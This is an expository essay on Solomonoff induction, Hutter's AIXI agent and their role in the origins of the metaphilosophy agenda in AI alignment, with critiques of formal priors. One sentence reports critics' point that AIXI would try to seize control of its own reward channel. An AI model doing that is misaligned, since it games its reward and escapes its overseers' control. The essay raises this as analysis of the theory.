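# Solomonoff Induction and the Origins of the Metaphilosophy Agenda in AI Alignment

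## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the idea of metaphilosophy

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical rule for predicting what comes next in a sequence of observations. It combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, giving short programs more weight than long ones. Early writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, treated it as a rare case of a philosophical question about good reasoning being turned into a formula. They also found gaps in the formula. Some of them, especially the computer engineer Wei Dai, came to think that the field needed a comparable theory of philosophical reasoning itself. Dai called this project solving metaphilosophy.

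### The problem of induction

Deductive reasoning derives what must follow from its premises, while inductive reasoning draws conclusions that its premises don't guarantee, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every morning on record. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) credits David Hume with the first explicit statement of the problem of justifying such conclusions, in 1739: "What is the foundation of all conclusions from experience?" Someone who answers that the future tends to resemble the past can support this only with past experience, and so assumes what they are trying to prove.

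A person who sets Hume's doubt aside must still choose among the many rules that fit any finite data. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16 fits the rule n², which gives 25 next, but it also fits n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4), which gives 49. Epicurus, around 300 BC, advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, while William of Occam advised keeping only the simplest.

Probability theory allows a compromise between them. A Bayesian reasoner lists some hypotheses, gives each a prior probability before seeing the data, and multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. Rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior probabilities. Pierre-Simon Laplace applied this method to the sunrise. He assumed that the sun rises each day with some fixed but unknown chance, treated all values of that chance as equally likely, and took the record to be 5,000 years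 long, or 1,826,213 days. The probability of no sunrise tomorrow is then 1 in 1,826,215.

That figure depends on Laplace's starting assumptions, which Bayes' rule does not supply. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) points out that the axioms of probability fix the posteriors once someone has chosen the priors. The axioms leave open both the priors and the list of hypotheses. Solomonoff proposed to settle both by including every hypothesis that a computer could run and basing the prior of each on the length of its program.

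### Building the universal prior

According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Ray Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s and exchanged views on induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who taught there. History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory* dates his first account of the theory to a 1960 conference at Caltech. He published it in a journal in two parts in 1964. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) offered four models of induction with few rigorous results. One model sets prior probabilities by the length of the inputs that a universal Turing machine needs to print a given sequence. Later writers cleaned up the definition, and their version appears below.

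The first step in the construction is to write the observations as a string of bits (zeros and ones). This excludes very little, since weather records, chess games and webcam footage can all be encoded in binary.

A universal Turing machine then supplies the hypotheses. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes by fixed rules, and a universal one can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it, much as a laptop can run different software. Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* describes a universal machine that reads its program from a one-way input tape, calculates on a work tape and prints on a one-way output tape. It may print a few bits and stop, print forever, or run forever without printing anything. A program fits the data x if its output begins with x, and whatever it prints after that is its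 prediction.

Program length provides the measure of simplicity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, named after Andrey Kolmogorov, who published the idea in 1965, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here U is the universal machine, p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of one thousand 9s with a random number of a thousand digits. A one-line loop can print the 9s, but a program that prints the random number has to contain the number.

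The weights come from an imaginary experiment. Suppose someone fills the input tape by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program then turns up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2 to the minus ℓ. The *universal prior* of x is the probability that the machine, fed in this way, prints something that begins with x:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

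The star stands for any continuation. The sum includes only minimal programs, which would no longer print x if they lost their last bit. Without this restriction, the sum would count the same program again for every string of unused bits added to its end.

Simple programs get more weight even though the coin does not favour them. Rathmanner and Hutter explain this by giving equal weight to all programs of exactly 12 bits. A 10-bit program appears among them four times, once for each way of adding two unused bits, while an 11-bit program appears twice. Each extra bit halves a program's share, so n extra bits divide it by 2ⁿ. The shortest program therefore accounts for so much of the sum that M(x) is close to 2^(−K(x)).

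Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction with M as the prior. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. Programs whose output departs from the data drop out of the sum, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Some inputs make the machine print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 add up to less than one. This makes M a *semimeasure*, which one can rescale to a proper probability or leave as it is.

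The same prior has a second form, equal to the sum above within a constant factor, in which the hypotheses give probabilities instead of printing one definite string:

$$M(x) \approx \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

The symbol ν ranges over all computable probability distributions and some semi-computable semimeasures that Leonid Levin added so that a program could list the class. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. A hypothesis influences the next prediction if it has a short description and gave high probability to the data already seen. Solomonoff contrasts this weighting with methods such as Minimum Description Length, which keep only the best hypothesis and so give it too much weight when several others do about as well.

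Some numbers may help. Take a 10-bit program and a 25-bit program that fit the data so far equally well. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻²⁵, so the odds in favour of the shorter one are 2¹⁵ to 1, or 32,768 to 1. Now suppose that they disagree about what follows. The 10-bit program treats every further bit as a fair coin toss, while the 25-bit program names each bit in advance. Whenever the longer program gets a bit right, it has given probability 1 to something its rival gave probability ½, and the odds shift towards it by a factor of two. A shift of that size is one bit of evidence. Fifteen bits of evidence cancel the shorter program's head start and leave the two level; after twenty, the longer program leads by 32 to 1. (A single wrong prediction would eliminate it, since it claimed certainty.)

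The sum over inputs chosen by coin tosses gives the same answer. Here the 10-bit program copies the rest of its input to the output, so printing the particular 15 bits that came up takes 15 more input bits, or 25 in total.

### Dominance, the error bound and invariance

Three theorems carry most of the theory. *Dominance* compares the universal prior with any computable distribution ν:

$$M(x) \ge c \cdot 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

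The constant c depends on neither x nor ν. The bound holds because the second form of the prior is a sum of nonnegative terms, including one for ν, so the sum is at least as large as that term. If ν has a 100-bit description, the universal prior assigns whatever happens at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that ν assigned it. This factor is a fixed penalty of about 100 bits, which over a million observations averages a ten-thousandth of a bit per observation.

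The ν include other people's computable priors, so the universal prior dominates Laplace's sunrise calculation too. In *Solomonoff induction*, an entry on the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, the alignment writer Yudkowsky argues that the mixture also includes, with a very low weight, an exact copy of the reader trying to guess the next bit, so Solomonoff induction can do worse than the reader only by a bounded amount.

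The *error bound* concerns the distance between prediction and truth. Suppose an unknown computable distribution μ generates the data. At each step t, take the difference between the probability of a 1 under the universal prior and under μ, and square it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total of these squares stays finite:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,K(\mu)\ln 2$$

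Here x with the subscript "<t" is the data before step t, and the right-hand side is about 0.35 times the complexity of the true source. Some statements of the theorem add a small constant, or have K(μ) ln 2 on the right because they count the errors on both symbols. The bound follows from dominance. Since M(x) is never smaller than μ(x) by more than a factor of about 2^K(μ), the expected logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is at most K(μ) ln 2. This expected logarithm is a sum of one term per step, each at least twice the squared error at that step.

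For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the total squared error over an infinite future is at most about 347. On average, then, at most about 34,700 predictions can miss the true probability by 0.1 or more. When the source is deterministic, a similar bound holds for the sum of the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong symbols. Laplace's rule has no such bound, because after n sunrises it gives a probability of 1/(n+2) that the sun will not rise next, and the sum of those terms grows without limit.

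The theorem limits the total errors but not when they occur. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits, for which the theorem allows about a million errors. A companion bound limits future errors and depends on the complexity of the source *given the data so far*. Once the image has appeared, a program with access to it needs only an instruction to repeat it, so the companion bound drops to almost nothing. If the future differs greatly from the past, this bound stays nearly as high as it was at the start.

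*Invariance* deals with the choice of universal machine, on which all of these quantities depend. For any two universal machines U and V,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c_{UV}$$

where the constant is the length of a program that lets U interpret programs written for V. Anyone who has a short program for V can run it on U by putting the interpreter in front. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is, so switching machines changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed number of bits, and changes the universal prior by at most a fixed factor. With enough data, predictions from the two machines converge. The theorem puts no ceiling on the constant, and for any string one can design a machine on which that string has complexity 1, a fact on which critics of the prior have built an objection.

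No program can compute the universal prior exactly. The sum requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and Alan Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no general method can determine this. One can, however, run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight when it prints x. The running total rises towards M(x) and comes within any chosen margin of it after finitely many steps, but there is no general way to tell when it has done so. Quantities that can be approximated in this way are called *limit-computable*. Solomonoff compares the prior to the square root of 2, which fractions can also only approximate. Approximations to the root come with a known margin of error, whereas approximations to the prior do not. He also shows that a predictor this general cannot be computable, because for any computable predictor one can construct sequences on which its total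 squared error grows in proportion to the sequence's length.

### AIXI

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's extension of Solomonoff induction from passive prediction to an agent whose actions affect what it later observes. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) notes that taking an umbrella has no influence on the weather, but a chess player can lose the whole game by one mistake and a patient can die of the wrong treatment.

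Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) combined two existing theories. Sequential decision theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Richard Bellman, gives the best course of action for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its environment. Solomonoff induction gives predictions when those probabilities are unknown. Hutter extended Solomonoff's universal prior to take the agent's actions as inputs, then substituted it for the unknown distribution. He called the result AIξ and its rewards "credits". The name had become AIXI by *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), and his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) presented the theory in full.

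The agent and its environment take turns in cycles numbered 1 to m, where m is the agent's lifetime. In cycle k the agent takes an action *a*, and the environment returns an observation *o*, such as a camera image, and a reward *r*, which is a number. Rewards can be rare: in chess, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. AIXI then chooses its action by this formula:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

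It is easiest to read from the right.

- The letter q stands for a program that models the whole environment. Given the agent's actions, the universal machine U running q prints a series of observations and rewards.
- The last sum adds up the weights, 2 to the minus length, of all programs that would print one particular series. Everything before cycle k has already happened, so a program that contradicts the agent's actual history contributes nothing.
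- The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life.
- Each of the other sums averages over what the agent might observe and receive in one cycle.
- Each "max" picks the best action in one cycle, given what the agent will have seen by then. The maxima and averages alternate because actions and observations do. A chess program's search has the same shape, with the opponent's best reply where AIXI has an average.
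- The "arg max" at the front returns the action that achieves the highest value, and AIXI takes it.

A simple example shows how AIXI weighs hypotheses. One cycle remains, the agent can go left or right, and two programs are consistent with its history. Under the first, which is 10 bits long, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing. Under the second, which is 12 bits long, going right earns 3 and going left earns nothing. The shorter program has four times the weight, so left scores 4 × 1 = 4, right scores 1 × 3 = 3, and AIXI goes left. If going right earned 5 under the 12-bit program, AIXI would go right, even though that program is the less probable hypothesis.

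AIXI is uncomputable because its prior is. Hutter notes that its actions are limit-computable if its lifetime is fixed and its sets of actions and perceptions are finite. His 2000 paper also describes a version with limits on computing time and program length. He claims this version is still more intelligent than any other agent within those limits, though its own running time grows exponentially. He regards AIXI as the first complete theory of artificial intelligence, with only computational problems left to solve.

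### Alignment, agent foundations and metaphilosophy

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want, including systems far more capable than the people who build them. Part of the problem is technical, because designers have to give a system a goal and check that it has it. Another part is deciding what the goal should be, which raises ethical questions.

Agent foundations is the branch of alignment research that seeks mathematical accounts of reasoning, decision and goals, usually before asking how a real machine could carry them out. Researchers associate it with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Solomonoff induction suits this approach because it defines ideal prediction without regard to computing limits. Yudkowsky's wiki entry is under the heading "Methodology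 of unbounded analysis", a fair label for the approach.

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In alignment writing, the word also covers how a machine could do philosophy well. This usage comes from Wei Dai. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, which introduces an interview with him, describes him as known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency systems and for long-standing contributions to AI safety and decision theory. The explainer *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* summarises his worry that an AI might hold mistaken philosophical assumptions and still have enough practical intelligence to cause an existential disaster. The assumptions could concern ethics, decision theory, infinity, or whether the universe is computable. Solomonoff induction assumes that the universe is computable, since the universal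 prior gives no weight to any environment that a computer could not simulate.

Dai distinguishes two kinds of AI that might avoid such mistakes. The designers of a *white-box metaphilosophical AI* would understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm, as Solomonoff did for prediction. A *black-box metaphilosophical AI* would consult the minds of human philosophers, and its designers would not need to know how philosophy works.

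## Why Solomonoff induction was taken as a case of solved reasoning

The designers of Dai's white-box AI would do for philosophy what Solomonoff did for prediction. This comparison is useful only if Solomonoff solved prediction in some sense. Several alignment writers held that he had, because he specified a procedure that would predict well given unlimited computing power.

### What "solved in principle" means

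A problem is *solved in principle* when someone can state a procedure that would succeed given unlimited computing power. In *Unbounded analysis*, an unfinished entry for his explanatory site Arbital, Yudkowsky calls such a procedure an unbounded solution and uses chess to explain it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly argued that a man was hidden inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess move doesn't follow necessarily from the one before it, the way each step in a calculation does.

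Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a method Poe had missed. A machine can list every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of every possible game. It can then work backwards from the final positions, assuming that each player always picks the best move available. The list is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine can examine every possible move, so it does not need to deduce the next one from the position.

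Nobody can run this search, because 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves a side give about 10¹¹⁸ lines of play. Shannon then considered a machine that searches only some way ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula, such as a count of the pieces. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 47 years later, and its builders needed several further ideas, including a way to skip branches that could not affect the choice of move.

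Other people had removed most of Poe's confusion by the time Shannon wrote. Ernst Zermelo had analysed chess as a finite game in 1913, and Yudkowsky himself attributes Shannon's advantage over Poe mainly to the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing on what computation is.

Solomonoff induction fits the definition only on a generous reading of "unlimited computing power". The chess search would finish on a large enough computer, whereas a program for the universal prior can only keep improving its estimate. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this because it covers procedures that no ordinary computer, however large, could complete.

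A solution in principle doesn't supply a usable algorithm, as those 47 years show, or a rule that a limited reasoner should follow. A person who tried to search the whole chess tree would run out of time on the first move. The full search also leaves out much good advice for people, because a perfect player who has already examined every line doesn't need it. For example, a losing player does well to complicate the position in the hope that the opponent will slip, and a player whose strong opponent makes an apparently terrible move should suspect a trap.

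The same gap exists in prediction. Solomonoff induction starts with every hypothesis it will ever use. People often give an idea no weight because they have not thought of it, and have to decide how much it deserves once somebody mentions it. The theory has no rule for doing this because the situation never arises in it. For the same reason, it is a poor description of human thought. Someone who prefers the simpler of two explanations isn't adding up programs, and no discovery in psychology would count for or against Solomonoff's theorems.

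### The claims for prediction and for action

Hutter made the most ambitious claims, but they differed for prediction and action. In his 2009 article on open problems, he called AIXI a "gold standard" for practical AI programs to aim at, as chess programs aim at perfect search. In the same article, he tempered his claim that only computational problems remain. He claimed victory for induction, but said that nobody could claim it yet for AIXI. AIXI still lacked a convincing definition of optimality, its convergence results were much weaker than Solomonoff's, and it had no rivals to compare it with.

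He also explains why a theory that ignores computing time can still be an advance. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody has stated precisely what success at those tasks is. Hutter presents AIXI as a proposed statement of the problem of intelligence, and compares it with quantum electrodynamics, which he describes as a complete theory of chemical processes. On this view, Solomonoff and Hutter contributed a precise statement of the problem as much as a solution to it.

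Rathmanner and Hutter wrote cautiously in 2011 that "it can be argued" that the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved. Hume, however, had asked for a justification of induction, which a formalization does not provide. The error bound holds if a computable process generates the data, and a sceptic can ask what justifies assuming that future data will come from such a process. Rathmanner and Hutter also compare the universal prior with the standard axioms of set theory, since it can be applied to any inductive problem much as all of mathematics can be formulated within those axioms.

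That comparison depends on treating every inductive problem as one of predicting the next item in a sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this on practical grounds, arguing that people find models satisfying but need only predictions to make decisions.

Yudkowsky went further than either text. In his wiki entry on Solomonoff induction, he calls the theory "a kind of perfect or rational ideal" for predicting sequences and adds that studying it can give important insights into how non-ideal reasoning should work in the real world. A theorem about unlimited computers does not establish this second claim, which needs a separate argument that limited reasoners do better by resembling the ideal.

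Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, cited Solomonoff's work as a reason for hope. His *So You Want to Save the World* concedes that the problem of building a safe AI was still vague, then lists other vague concepts that people had formalized: complexity (Kolmogorov), induction (Solomonoff), rationality (John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern), and information (Shannon). The title of his 2013 post describes the expected route, from philosophy to math to engineering.

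AIXI also gave researchers a standard for what it would mean to understand an agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses AIXI partly as a foil, because AIXI stands outside the environment it reasons about. But the paper also presents AIXI as an agent whose workings its writers feel they "really understand", and sets the same kind of understanding as a goal for agents inside the world.

### From chess to philosophy

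These texts together suggest an argument that none of them sets out in full:

1. A person who could not write a program for a task even with unlimited computing power is confused about what the task involves.
2. For prediction, people can write the program.
3. The old confusion about prediction has therefore gone.
4. Other philosophical questions may yield to the same treatment.

The opening premise is nearly a truism, because any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one. Someone who has no solution for the unlimited case therefore has none for the real one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about a programmer who believes that a chess machine should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". The programmer writes the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves, and uses random numbers for goodness in the meantime. The programmer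 sees that "ideal goodness" was a name for the unsolved part only when nothing else is left to write. Asking "Can I write code yet?" at a whiteboard would have exposed the gap sooner.

The claim about prediction holds with two qualifications. The program approaches its answer but never outputs a final one, and the answer depends on the choice of universal machine.

The inference that the confusion has gone is the weakest step, and Yudkowsky's own entry gives reasons to doubt it. He warns that an unbounded solution can leave out what was confusing. His example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would ever do. But an agent can only do this if it is larger than its successor, so each generation would have to be weaker than the last. The simulation also leaves open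 the interesting question of how an agent can reasonably trust something whose actions it can't predict in detail. Yudkowsky suggests that a paper being too easy to write is a warning sign of this kind of omission.

Solomonoff induction partly passes this test. People were unsure how to trade simplicity against fit, and the theory gives a definite rule, in which each extra bit of program length needs one bit of evidence to offset it. People were also unsure where good hypotheses come from. The theory lists every program, so nobody has to invent hypotheses. Inventing them may be the harder half of the problem for a working scientist, and exhaustive listing removes it, much as exact simulation removes the problem of trusting a successor.

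Extending the case to other philosophical questions relies on a track record, and Muehlhauser's list contains only successes. A fair estimate would also count the concepts that people tried and failed to formalize. Chess and prediction have the further advantage of a built-in definition of success. Checkmate wins the game, and the next observation shows how good a forecast was. Solomonoff could prove an error bound because "error" already had a meaning. Ethics has no agreed definition of success, so anyone who proposed a formula for it would first have to say what the formula was supposed to get right.

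A formal statement can be useful even when it is wrong. Yudkowsky calls AIXI a watershed for alignment because Hutter specified it completely. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. This is a more modest case for formalization than the argument from chess, and it doesn't depend on the formalism having solved the problem.

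### Whether the ideal can guide limited reasoners

In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* (2018), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist directly challenged Yudkowsky's claim that the ideal offers insights for real reasoning. He argues that most theories of ideal belief have the same structure. They start with a set S of strategies that real agents could run, and observations give some information about which of them work well. They then define a rule R that searches all of S and either follows the strategy that has done best or averages over S, giving more weight to the better performers. R will unsurprisingly compete with the best strategy in S, since it has access to all of them, but R is usually not in S itself. In Solomonoff's case, S contains the computable predictors, and R is an uncomputable mixture of them.

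Every agent an engineer can build is a member of S. If averaging over models and penalizing complexity are both good ideas, an engineer can write a program that does some of each, but that program is one more member of S for R to search. The theory's guarantee covers only the extra benefit of averaging and penalizing on a scale that no computer could manage.

For the same reason, nostalgebraist rejects the common description of good practical methods as approximations to the ideal. One could equally say that a strong chess player approximates a rule of polling every possible player and trusting each according to past results. The player's moves will resemble the rule's output, but the player doesn't choose them by polling anyone.

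A commenter on the post suggested that some practical methods do have the structure of R. Neural architecture search, for example, tries out a sample of network designs and concentrates on the promising ones. Nostalgebraist replied that theory mostly follows practice, as with Occam's razor, which came long before Solomonoff. He compared the ideals to a theory of rationality that reads "do the most rational thing, and also, remember to stay hydrated". Rational people will usually conform to it, and drinking water is good advice, but the theory's success comes entirely from its opening clause. If the comparison is fair, such ideals should be good at explaining successful methods afterwards but poor at suggesting new ones. He thought machine learning supported this, since researchers did not derive neural networks from Bayesian principles.

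Another commenter corrected his mathematics, pointing out that the universal prior belongs to a class of functions that a program can approximate from below, and that it does at least as well as every member of that class, up to a constant factor. So the strategies R competes with need not all be weaker than R. The correction is sound, but the practical objection remains, because no real agent can run R.

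A third reply cited versions of AIXI that can reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. nostalgebraist conceded that he had overlooked relevant work, but he distinguished a theory for agents of equal power from one for agents of arbitrarily low power. He said the cited results might explain why an idealized agent is well designed but could not show whether a real robot is.

His argument proves less than it may seem to, because part of Solomonoff's method works at a practical scale. Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 weather models, gives them equal starting weights, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and uses the weighted average of their predictions. The reasoning behind dominance applies to any list of hypotheses, so the average gives the whole record at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the best model gives it, a loss of at most about 10 bits. This average is a feasible strategy,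 and it need not be one of the thousand models. The post allows for such cases in its closing lines, which say that search has practical implications when the set is weak enough to leave something feasible outside it. But the forecaster loses universality, because the results depend on which thousand models are on the list, and the universal prior offers little help in choosing them.

### Porter's objection and the replies

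Six years earlier, Mitchell Porter had objected to the scope of the ideal in *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* (2012). He was writing about MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and "Friendly AI", an older name for AI with good goals. He used *computational epistemology* to mean the view that knowing the world means finding the simplest machine (a set of states and rules for moving between them) that could have produced one's data. Solomonoff induction is a version of this view.

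Porter accepts that the method can identify which states cause which, but denies that it can reveal what those states are like. An AI might build a correct causal model of a human brain, including the events that people call pain, yet have no way to learn that those events are painful. Its designers would have to label them. If the designers held a false theory of mind, they would build it into the system, which could not discover the mistake. A false theory of physics would be less dangerous, because rival physical theories make different predictions and the system can use the method to choose between them.

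His positive proposals are much more speculative. He recommends transcendental phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that starts from the structure of experience, and suggests that entangled electrons in the brain may be the physical basis of consciousness. One commenter called his central complaint a category error, like thinking that knowledge of circuit design is incomplete because it doesn't account for the classes in a Java program. Another asked why the builders of an intelligent machine should care about consciousness at all. Someone replied that an AI will find it hard to act ethically if it doesn't know who is conscious.

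A narrower version of the objection does not depend on Porter's physics. Suppose two people accept the same program as the best account of a cat's behaviour and nervous system, but disagree about whether the cat feels pain. They expect the same observations, so no observation will settle their disagreement, and the universal prior cannot represent it because the prior gives weights only to programs. Rathmanner and Hutter would presumably answer that decisions need only predictions. But the decision whether to give the cat an anaesthetic depends on whether it feels pain. In AIXI, whoever sets the rewards would have to settle that question through the reward signal.

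Porter also criticized the idea of leaving hard philosophical questions to an AI or to simulated researchers. One commenter agreed, writing that philosophical problems are problems because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, not because they are well-specified tasks that need too much computing. To illustrate, the commenter asked readers to imagine a program that needed a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will. The commenter thought that someone who had the right procedure could probably carry it out with little computing power. If the commenter is right, unlimited computing power doesn't help until somebody has done the philosophy. Another reader noted that this argument resembled Dai's view that a safe AI requires metaphilosophy.

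The exchange then turned to whether a single procedure, narrower than the whole human mind, could solve all philosophical problems. The commenter who raised the question was pessimistic about finishing in time without one, because each advance seemed to reveal more problems, including a list of open ones about Solomonoff induction, and there was no good way to check that an apparent advance was real. The respondent thought a single procedure very unlikely, but observed that people outside science might have thought it just as unlikely that one procedure could handle every empirical question. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because scientists can usually find out by experiment when their procedure fails.

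## Whether any fixed formal prior can capture induction

Critics of Solomonoff induction doubt that science already has a single procedure, a possibility that had encouraged the hope for one in philosophy. Their mildest objection is that the universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of computer. Dai made the most far-reaching objection in 2005, arguing that any prior a person can write down will rule out something that a sensible person would not.

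### The choice of machine

Choosing a universal Turing machine is like choosing a programming language. Suppose someone has seen 1,000 zeros and wants to predict the next bit. In most languages, "print zeros forever" is a shorter program than "print 1,000 zeros, then ones forever". But a perverse designer could build a language in which the first program takes 45 bits and the second only 5. The second program then starts with odds of 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) to 1 in its favour. The 1,000 zeros don't change these odds, because both programs output them, so a reasoner using this language confidently expects a 1.

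The usual defence is that predictions from different machines converge, given enough data from a computable source. If the next bit is another zero, the switching program is permanently ruled out. The designer could add more programs that switch later, but the error bound limits how much they can distort the predictions. For a source that takes 45 bits to describe in this language, the squared errors add up to at most about 16 over an infinite future.

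The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, finds this defence weaker than it sounds. Anyone making a prediction has only a finite record, and the invariance theorem does not limit how much two machines can differ on it. Sterkenburg also points out that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing the weights in a mixture of hypotheses. Those weights are a prior, so the question of where priors come from remains.

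Commenters on Dai's (2012) LessWrong post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, tried to remove the arbitrariness of choosing a universal machine. One suggested averaging over all universal machines, and another replied that averaging over infinitely many machines requires choosing weights. A third was content to pick a machine that looked simple, such as Turing's original, and trusted that it was within a few thousand bits of the "right" one.

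A difference of a few thousand bits between machines hardly matters to a system that watches a webcam, which supplies far more than that every second, but it matters a great deal when evidence is scarce. Dai asks what Solomonoff induction implies about whether the universe has a creator or is a simulation. If the rival answers predict the same observations, no evidence can change their relative probabilities, which will always depend on the choice of machine.

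### Priors that make AIXI misbehave

For AIXI, more data may never correct a bad choice of universal Turing machine. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it can learn from every mistake, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this difference to construct priors under which AIXI behaves absurdly.

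Their *dogmatic prior* starts from any computable policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for every possible history. Take the policy of doing nothing. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent does nothing, but pays zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. They then combine the two:

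$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ε is a small positive number. The new prior is still universal, because it gives some weight to every environment that ξ covers. While the agent does nothing, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, acting is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε). If ε is 0.01, an agent that expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing will keep doing nothing and never find out whether hell exists.

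Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* applies to an AIXI with a fixed lifetime of m cycles and, in the simplest case, two actions. The universal Turing machine that defines the prior reads the first m bits of every program as instructions to swap the agent's actions or leave them unchanged. All lists of instructions have equal weight, so the agent expects the same outcomes whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural. Its shortest program is longer than m bits, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

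The same constructions undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent. That claim relies on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which adds up an agent's rewards across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum when the measure uses a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", but allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

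Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as though that environment were real. Such an agent will eventually break the dogmatic rule and learn that nothing terrible happens. It will also try actions that really are disastrous, so the remedy suits environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes.

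### What computable approximations lose

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but its defenders reply that people can approximate it. Sterkenburg cites a 2023 dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth, according to which this reply conflicts with the earlier one about convergence.

The dilemma rests on a construction that Hilary Putnam used against Carnap's inductive logic in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of bits by repeatedly computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choosing the less likely value. The sequence is computable, since the predictor is. Yet the predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above ½, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. For every computable predictor, there is therefore a computable sequence that it can't learn.

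Two approximations to the universal prior can leave out different hypotheses, and then they aren't guaranteed to converge, however much data they share. In an extreme case, one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss and another is certain that every bit will be zero. On an endless run of zeros, the first gives each zero a probability of ½ forever and the second gives it 1. Defenders of Solomonoff induction therefore can't appeal to both convergence and approximations at once, because the convergence guarantee holds for priors that nobody can compute and doesn't extend to their approximations.

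One way to avoid this problem is to accept only approximations that mix the same list of programs, such as all those that produce each bit within a certain time. Their predictions would converge on data from any program on the list. But choosing a list means assuming more about the world than that it is computable, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

Sterkenburg asks more broadly whether Solomonoff's proposal is an exception to a standard lesson of machine learning, that no learning method is universal. Putnam required a universal method to learn every computable pattern and to be computable itself, and his construction shows that no method can do both. Levin's addition of semimeasures to the class of hypotheses seems to avoid this conflict, because the enlarged class has universal members, including M.

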